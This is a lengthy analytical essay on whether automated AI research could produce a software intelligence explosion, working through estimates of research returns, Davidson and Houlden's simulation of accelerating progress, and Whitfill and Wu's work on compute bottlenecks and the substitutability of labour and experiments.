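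### Growing hardware may have flattered the estimates

All of these AI estimates come from years when companies were rapidly adding computers, and there are two ways this could have made r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware.

More computers let researchers run more experiments, so counting only researchers overstates their contribution to progress. Suppose software triples in efficiency each year while the number of researchers doubles and computing for experiments triples. Counting only researchers gives an r of 1.58. If labour and computing matter equally, so that 1 percent more of either adds half a percent to research effort, r falls to 1.23.

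The result is lower still when the stock of computers is fixed, because only the labour half of research effort grows as automated researchers multiply. Doubling the labour then produces 0.61 doublings of software, which is too few for steady doubling. The equal weights are invented, but the growth rates are similar to those that Cunningham and colleagues cite for leading AI companies. A reasonable way of counting effort can therefore change the prediction from accelerating growth to slowing growth.

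Hardware growth can also make old discoveries look like new progress, because some algorithms save a great deal of computing in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

The main evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found that algorithms for the first and longest stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest systems.

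To see how this distorts an estimate, take an extreme formula that Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is the computing used in training and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Researchers usually cannot observe A directly, so they divide capability by T and call the result software progress. Suppose A stays at 1,000. When T rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000, so the measured software level rises tenfold, from 10 to 100, even though nobody has discovered anything.

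The same formula shows what could happen when hardware stops growing. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it further to 1,000 adds no capability because there is not enough computing power to use the better algorithms.

The real effect must be weaker than this, since algorithms did improve at small scale. If the rate of improvement on fixed hardware fell from 2.5-fold a year to 1.5-fold, with the same growth in research effort, an r of 1.4 would become about 0.6. Even this correction is probably too large, because a company that stopped buying computers today would still have very large ones and might find many improvements that work only at that scale.

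Eth and Davidson suggest another reason returns would diminish more steeply with fixed hardware. Each increase in computing may have opened up a new set of easy improvements. Without more computing, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale after the easy ones were gone.

### Why r could be higher

Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as training a model further on particular skills or giving it software that lets it use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such innovation often improved performance in a particular area as much as using five times more computing power for training. Because these gains multiply those from better training, Eth and Davidson think including them could raise r by up to a factor of two.

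Estimates of overall progress also suggest a higher r. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms for the main training run improve 3-fold a year and another in which the whole development process improves 10-fold. With the same growth in effort, the 10-fold figure gives an r 2.1 times as high. But they also list an estimate of 3.5-fold for the whole process, which would raise r by only 14 percent.

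Better software also makes AI systems more capable, and the number of researchers they could replace may not capture how much that helps. Eth and Davidson allow for another factor of up to two to account for this. I find this adjustment harder to assess than the one for later training, because the data may already include some of the gain. More efficient training is one of the main ways to make a system more capable.

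Fixed hardware might also restrict research less than the historical record suggests. Chan and colleagues mention experiments that use less computing, better predictions from small experiments to large systems, and kinds of research that need little computing. Such predictions have some precedent. As Eth and Davidson note, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems it had trained with less than a thousandth as much computing.

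### Is today's feedback loop strong enough?

An r above 1 leads to acceleration only if better software also supplies enough extra research, which it may not do while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs.

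They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software progress) > 1

The first number comes from assuming that software and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. The third comes from the relationship between scores and training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. Doubling either then adds about 4.5 points. Steady doubling therefore requires that a gain of 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must raise effort by about 15 percent.

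The second number, the productivity gain per point, is the hardest to find. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

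Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If software improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point and the loop is already strong enough. If research effort has been growing 5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 23 percent. Faster growth in effort is plausible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's nine economists, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

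Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in September 2026 that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a gap that large would mean that AI had raised research effort by only about 30 to 60 percent over those 16 points, rather than quadrupling it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust researchers' reports of their own productivity.

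Naam has good reasons to doubt that AI can do research alone. OpenAI's internal records show that its models finished 86 percent of research tasks without help when a person would need less than 15 minutes. They had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that would typically take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's standard coding tests, a leading model reached the same rate on tasks of about three hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap suggests that test results exaggerate how much research AI can do by itself.

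According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 summary of the debate, lists diminishing returns and the lack of visible acceleration among Naam's other arguments. It also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That conclusion alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because it implies that β is above zero but not that β is larger than λ.

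METR soon found evidence against the claim that progress had not sped up. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

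Software progress may have sped up more than 1.9-fold. If software and computing each accounted for half of the earlier growth in scores, and computing kept contributing at its old rate, then software improved 2.8 times as fast as before.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

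A faster pace does not by itself show that r is above 1. As AI takes over more research tasks, research effort rises quickly for a while, so progress can speed up even if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Anthropic's training compute was also still growing, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI progress speeds up with such inputs held fixed.

The same distinction applies to an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Noahpinion quotes as the opposing view to Naam's. Patel expects AI to master AI research as it has mastered mathematics, because in both fields it can check its answers and practise thousands of times. An automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do roughly 50 times as much work each week. Replacing people with such researchers could greatly speed up progress almost immediately. But the switch happens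 only once, and whether later doublings take more or less time still depends on r.

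## A model in which returns fall as software nears its limits

The basic model keeps r constant as software improves, but returns must eventually fall, because no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden include such a limit in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which estimates how fast AI progress would become after AI took over AI research, and how far it would go before fading.

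In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, an AI company automates all of its research and never pauses to let people check or understand the results, while its stock of computers stays constant. Automation could add a little research labour or an enormous amount, so they assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking in total.

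In this model, one doubling of software means any improvement that helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. In these units, r = 1 is again the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
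| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation runs many times, drawing random values from these ranges each time. It draws the distance uniformly and the other three inputs log-uniformly, so the initial speed-up, for example, is as likely to fall between 2 and 8 as between 8 and 32.

The initial speed-up is the pace of software progress just after full automation divided by its pace from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in several ways. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. If software supplies half of all progress and the other half stays the same, software progress must be about 10 times as fast to produce that average. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. The research behind AI 2027, a scenario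 of very rapid AI progress, produced a factor of 21 from a different survey, in which researchers expected to work 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power.

The model's own equation gives a speed-up factor of 15. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work and share the same computers for experiments. Making each of them think 30 times as fast adds no duplication, so it contributes a larger factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, below all of these estimates, because they wanted to be cautious and expected weaker AI systems to have made some of the easy improvements already.

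The parameter p has the same role as λ in the basic model. Its median of 0.3 comes from multiplying a λ of 0.6, for which they know of no good evidence, by 0.5 to account for the computing power that experiments need.

The starting value of r is based on the computer vision estimate of 1.4. A series of judgement-based adjustments raises that estimate to as high as 4, then lowers it to 1.2. In about 58 percent of runs, r starts above 1.

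### How far software could improve

To estimate how far software is from its limits, Davidson and Houlden first compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in 30 years, and guess that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸. If the two are equally capable, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, a difference of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

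Human learning could itself be much better, and they list seven ways.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
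| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Faster communication than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The first row rests on a comparison with language models, which learn best from about 20 pieces of data per adjustable parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. Brains may follow a different rule, but people do not live long enough to learn from thousands of years of experience.

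Multiplying the low ends gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extreme and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so they cut the high end to 10. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives a range of 6 to 16. They count each order of magnitude as a year of progress because effective compute, the computing used in training adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year.

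Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. It takes the estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning from Davidson and Houlden and changes only the starting point, so its figure is not independent of theirs.

### One run by hand

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. After each doubling, it sets the length of the next one:

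next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The exponent is zero when r is 1, negative when r is higher and positive when r is lower. The simulation then lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit:

fall in r per doubling = starting r / number of doublings to the limit

Since r is p divided by β and p stays fixed, a falling r means a rising β, so ideas get harder to find at an increasing rate as software approaches its limit.

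To run the model with the median values, we need the first doubling time and the number of doublings to the limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They estimate that training efficiency has doubled only about every six months, but they judge that one such doubling helps research as much as doubling the number of copies twice. An eightfold speed-up shortens three months to 11.4 days.

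At the recent pace, software doubles four times a year and supplies half of AI progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software. The limit, 11 years away, is then 88 doublings away. (A footnote in the paper converts at four doublings a year, but it counts doublings of effective compute, each of which equals about two of software.)

The first doubling takes 11.4 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so the second doubling takes 0.966 times as long, or 11.0 days. Meanwhile, r drops by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, to 1.186. The exponent is now −0.047, so the third doubling takes 10.7 days. Continuing in the same way gives this path.

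| Doublings completed | r | Next doubling time (days) | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 9.8 | 54 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 8.9 | 100 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 144 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 8.9 | 187 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 10.0 | 233 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 12.3 | 287 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 26.8 | 458 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 113 | 978 |

The doubling time shrinks by a quarter until r falls to 1, then grows. Software does not get close to its limit in a reasonable time. After 60 of the 88 doublings, the next one takes almost four years.

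Doubling is exactly steady only at the moment when r equals 1, between the acceleration and the slowdown. If r starts below 1, growth slows from the beginning. But near r = 1 the doubling time changes very little. In the median run, each of the 17 doublings from the eighth to the 24th takes at most 10 percent longer than the shortest. Together they take about five months, and software gets more than 100,000 times better. Someone measuring progress during those months would probably report steady exponential growth, and would see no sign in the trend that it was about to end.

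Because r falls in a straight line, it reaches 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the limit, where r₀ is its starting value. That fraction is about 17 percent if r₀ is 1.2 and 72 percent if r₀ is 3.6, the top of the range.

### How much progress fits into a year

The median run completes about 35 doublings in its first year, equal to 4.4 years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. Most of this comes from the initial speed-up. If the doubling time had stayed at 11.4 days, the run would have completed 32 doublings in that year, equal to four years of progress.

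Davidson and Houlden report these probabilities for the full set of random runs:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They estimate roughly a 60 percent chance that three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and a 20 percent chance that ten years will, though they advise against trusting more than one significant figure. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Compressing 30 years into one would require either far more room for improvement than they assume or a radically different way of building AI.

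To show which inputs matter most, the next table gives the years of progress in the first year when one input is at the low or high end of its range and the others are at their medians.

| Input changed | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Starting r | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

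A larger initial speed-up, like extra hardware in the basic model, takes software through the same levels sooner, so it can't raise the level at which r reaches 1. Even a 32-fold speed-up brings less than seven years of progress in the first year if the other inputs stay at their medians. With a starting r of 3.6, software reaches its limit within the year, so the distance to that limit matters more in such runs.

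A reader on LessWrong analyzed the simulation in a similar way, and Davidson endorsed the result in the discussion. With r fixed at 1, fitting three years of progress into one requires an initial speed-up of at least 6, slightly below the median. Fitting ten years into one is harder because it requires both a high r and distant limits. Either removing the limits or setting r to 3.6 raises its probability to about 60 percent. When the reader kept the limits but held r constant until software reached them, the probability was 33 percent. The gradual decline in r therefore lowers the probability from 33 percent to 18 percent.

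The median run is even more sensitive to the decline. If r stayed at 1.2 up to the limit, software would complete all 88 doublings in ten and a half months, instead of 35 in a year. The straight-line fall in r affects the outcome as much as any of the four inputs, yet the simulation never varies it. Davidson and Houlden concede that it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen sharply while software is still far from its limits, perhaps because further progress needs enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

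Davidson suspects that the rule makes r fall too slowly when r starts high. If r started at 4 and the limits were 15 orders of magnitude away, he would expect a good chance of r falling below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude, whereas the straight line keeps it above 1 for more than 11.

### Two variants

In the main version, AI fully automates research from the first day. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually over about five years before reaching the full initial speed-up. Since this variant starts earlier, when software is less advanced, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 and move the limits three years further away. The probability of three years of progress in one year stays almost the same, at 59 percent, but the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent.

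Davidson explained that this happened because the higher inputs outweighed an opposing effect. Earlier AI systems should use up some of the easy improvements and leave less for a later explosion. When he left the inputs unchanged, the gradual version produced a slower explosion.

The other variant accounts for the time needed to train each new generation of AI, which changes the results by at most a couple of percentage points.

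### Are the ranges more than guesses?

The sharpest criticism on LessWrong was of Davidson and Houlden's guess about the limits of software, which was that a better learning algorithm could beat the brain's by a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why the factor could not be 300, or three million, since the known laws of physics hardly rule those out.

Davidson agreed that this number was "especially ungrounded". He had asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain and how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. He accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He didn't regard this as a fault in the model, because nobody knows how far away the limits are and the results ought to reflect that.

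Another comment, which Davidson conceded was right, weakened one of the paper's reasons for caution. Davidson and Houlden had noted that the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency, for models at the level of GPT-2, was only about a hundredfold. That figure measures how much less computing it takes to reach a fixed ability, while the limit in their growth model concerns how much more ability a fixed amount of computing could produce, which may have far more room to grow.

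He then reran the simulation, allowing up to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement on human learning instead of 10. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10 percent. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The three-year result therefore holds up well against this criticism, unlike the ten-year result.

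More broadly, the critic complained that the paper looked more rigorous than its evidence allowed. It ran to 40 pages, with growth equations and thousands of words on parameter values, but much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from guesses by five people at AI companies. Casual readers might mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input from several angles. Writing out the equations let others substitute their own numbers, as some commenters had already done. But he sympathised with the worry about false precision. He removed the word "exactly" from a sentence about how dramatic the explosion would be, and added warnings that guesswork had strongly influenced the results.

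He also defended the evidence. The data on r make it plausible that returns are already too low for an explosion, and ten orders of magnitude is a very large improvement by the standards of most technologies. Both points constrain the forecast, but only loosely, because the estimates of r are so imprecise.

Another commenter objected, much as Tadepalli does to the basic model, that extra copies may not substitute for smarter AI. Davidson also expected greater intelligence to drive most of the progress. He had estimated how much a small rise in ability helps research, converted that benefit into an equivalent number of extra copies, and assumed that each further rise would help as much as the last. Literal copies would surely become less useful long before there were as many as the model implies, but he hoped that ignoring this would roughly cancel out the error in the conversion.

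That is a hope about two large errors, and nobody can check it without data on researchers more capable than the best humans, which doesn't exist. Davidson was even less confident about training data. Recent AI progress has relied heavily on text that people had already put on the internet, but automated researchers would have to create much of their own training data. He said the lack of careful thought about this problem was one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most work on intelligence explosions.

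## When experiments need compute too

Automated researchers need computers both to run on and to test their ideas. They usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works better. If better software doubles the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run, the number of models they can train does not automatically double.

Experiments already use most of the compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought experiments would probably hold back progress, but that AI labour could get much more insight out of the same compute. The basic model leaves out compute for experiments,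 and Tadepalli leaves the division of compute between researchers and experiments to future work.

### How σ changes the condition for steady doubling

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, puts both uses of compute into one equation. Let K be the compute for experiments and M the compute that runs AI researchers, who supply research labour L = AM. Research effort is then

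E = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on experiments, between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output. Economists call the formula a constant-elasticity production function because σ stays the same however much of each input there is.

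For growth, the number to watch is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1 percent:

s = (1−γ)L^ρ / [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]

In the basic model, s is always 1. When experiments also need compute, a 1 percent rise in the software level raises labour by 1 percent, effort by s percent and the growth rate of software by λs − β percent. Software therefore doubles at a steady rate as long as λs = β, or s = 1/r. How s changes as more labour shares the same experiments depends on σ.

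| σ | s as software improves | Steady doubling in the long run | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | rises to 1 | λ = β | λ > β |
| 1 | stays at 1−γ | (1−γ)λ = β | (1−γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | falls to 0 | β = 0 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, the basic model's condition applies again. Even if r is above 1, growth may slow at first, as it does when a fixed human team works alongside AI.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes E = K^γ L^(1−γ), so only part of each rise in labour turns into effort. Steady doubling then requires an r of 1/(1−γ), which is 2 if γ is ½. Davidson and Houlden made this correction when they halved λ to allow for experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use a γ of about two-thirds, which raises the required r to about 3. Using figures for AI laboratories, they find that this cuts effective returns to about a third of their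 previous value, well below the level needed for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is consistent with a γ of two-thirds.

A better efficiency function can compensate when σ is 1. Steady doubling then requires ν(A) to rise as A^(β/((1−γ)λ)). With λ = β and γ = ½, the labour that a computer supplies would have to quadruple each time the software level doubles.

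When σ is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers could supply only a limited amount of effort, so growth stalls for any positive β, whatever the efficiency function. Steady doubling again requires β = 0, as in Romer's model with a fixed number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion fairly implausible in this case because it would need a negative β, which would also let a fixed team of humans set off an explosion without any AI.

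### A ceiling on research effort

Suppose σ is 0.5, the two weights are equal, and a company devotes K units of compute to each use. Then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

E = 2AK / (A+1)

At A = 1, effort is K. Software that is ten times better raises effort to 1.82K, and software that is a million times better raises it to just under 2K, so better software can at most double the starting effort.

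The next table shows how this affects growth when λ is 1 and β is ½, so that r is 2. Software initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant. The last column uses the basic model, in which experiments need no compute.

| Software level | Effort | Years with K for each use | Years with 2K for each use | Years in the basic model, with K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
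| 2 | 1.33K | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.60K | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.78K | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.88K | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 1.94K | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 2.00K | 46 | 23 | 2.8 |

(The effort column is for K units of compute per use. With 2K, every entry doubles.)

In the basic model, these values lead to a singularity in year 2.9. When experiments also need compute, s starts at ½, which is exactly 1/r, so doubling is steady for an instant and then slows down. A higher r would only delay the slowdown. In this example s is 1/(A + 1), so growth speeds up until A reaches r − 1. If λ is 1 and β is ¼, for instance, r is 4, which would give a violent explosion in the basic model. Here, the growth rate peaks at A = 3, just 14 percent above its starting value.

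Doubling the compute for both uses raises the ceiling on effort from 2K to 4K, but the ceiling also starts to bind sooner. Effort reaches 90 percent of its maximum at A = 9 whatever the value of K, and software gets there after 1.9 years instead of 3.8. So, as in the basic model, more hardware only speeds up progress, and the ceiling binds at the same software level.

That changes if the extra hardware goes to only one use. Doubling the compute for experiments raises the ceiling to 4K, and effort takes 3.4 years to reach 90 percent of it, at A = 18. Doubling the compute that runs researchers leaves the ceiling at 2K, and effort approaches it sooner.

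A sensible company would also move compute from researchers to experiments as its researchers became more efficient. With the best split of 2K units, effort is 4AK/(1+√A)². As A grows, nearly all the compute goes to experiments and effort approaches a ceiling of 4K. Reallocation therefore allows one more doubling of effort but doesn't remove the limit.

How much a ceiling matters depends heavily on σ. If labour and experiments have equal weights and start at equal amounts, effort can rise by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

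| σ | Maximum rise in effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 | no limit |

This maximum also limits how long software could double at a steady rate, even with an ideal efficiency function. Steady growth requires one doubling of effort for every r doublings of software, so if effort can double only once, software can double steadily only r times.

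Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes a forecast by Epoch AI that assumes such a ceiling. Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concluded that a software-only singularity would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. The steady-growth limit gives almost the same answer. If effort can rise at most fivefold and r is 1.4, progress must fall below its starting pace by the time software is about ten times better.

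### Four laboratories and two answers

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one laboratory in one year.

They relied on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per worker, and the response is large if one can easily replace the other. For a company that minimises its costs,

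ln(research compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. The baseline estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make labour and compute good substitutes, and the basic model's condition would hold in the long run.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments the company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

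The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls tenfold, and laboratories respond by using 100 times as much research compute per worker. The mix of inputs has changed 100-fold in response to a tenfold price change, so σ is 2. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 100-fold, and the input we measure is experiments at that scale. Each experiment now costs ten times as much as before, but the number of experiments per worker hasn't changed, so σ is 0.

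Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

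They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate in the last row, 0.89, is below 1 rather than above it. Whitfill gave the reason for such a correction in an online discussion. If better algorithms also make experiments more efficient, then effective compute has become cheaper much faster than rental prices have fallen, and the growth in compute per worker was a weaker response to a larger price change. Assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months gives a σ of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could be on either side of 1. A σ of exactly 0.89 would allow effort to rise about 270-fold before it hits the ceiling.

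The data are thin. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Research compute is the weakest number, because the laboratories don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The fixed share also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the frontier version's close fit (it explains 98 percent of the variation) is partly automatic.

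Neither version clearly deserves more trust. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

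### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Researchers could raise the ceiling by learning from smaller experiments, which Whitfill and Wu account for with a multiplier. If researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But a fixed multiplier raises the ceiling only once. To keep raising it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

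Forethought doubts that research depends so heavily on frontier-sized experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. The lack of a slowdown is good evidence against a σ near zero for frontier experiments, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and could have partly offset the loss of experiments.

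Better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic improvements have done this in the past. If doubling the software level doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments the same computers can run, research effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ. The condition for steady doubling is again λ = β.

The efficiency of experiments may improve more slowly than that. Suppose it rises by θ (theta) percent when the software level rises by 1 percent, with θ between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input sets the pace in the long run, a result that Whitfill worked out for separate technologies of thinking and experimenting. Effort then grows as A^θ, and software doubles steadily if

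λθ = β

When θ = 0, this condition is the same as with a fixed ceiling, and when θ = 1, it is the same as in the basic model. When θ = ½, steady doubling requires r = 2. For any σ below 1, the long-run outcome depends on θ, and σ affects only how soon the slower-growing input becomes the main limit on progress.

Whether θ is above zero depends on what the experiments have to test. Suppose an improvement raises the efficiency of small and large training runs equally, and the company uses the gain to train a more capable flagship model. A test at the new model's level then takes as much compute as a test at the old model's level did before the improvement. Software improvements cancel out of Whitfill and Wu's count of frontier experiments for this reason. The company could keep testing on models of a fixed ability, which would take steadily less compute, but the results would have to apply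 to increasingly more capable models.

A constant-compute model posted on LessWrong in March 2026 also lets ideas improve both inputs. Its author objects that σ describes how labour and experiments combine at a given moment, while an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas make the same inputs more productive over time. Let a and b be the percentages by which progress speeds up with 1 percent more experiments and 1 percent more labour. If research labour per unit of compute rises as A^η, steady doubling requires

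aθ + bη = β

The author considers the gain in researchers' effectiveness, η here, probably the most important unknown, and nobody can measure it yet.

The objection is correct that a small σ alone doesn't settle the question. But the model multiplies fixed powers of its inputs, which builds in σ = 1. With a lower σ, a and b would change as one input outgrew the other. Whitfill and Wu also went beyond estimating a static number by putting their formula inside a growth equation, but they left θ out of that equation.

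Forethought has other reasons for expecting a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. And σ tends to be higher over longer periods. Jones has suggested this may be because people need time to invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

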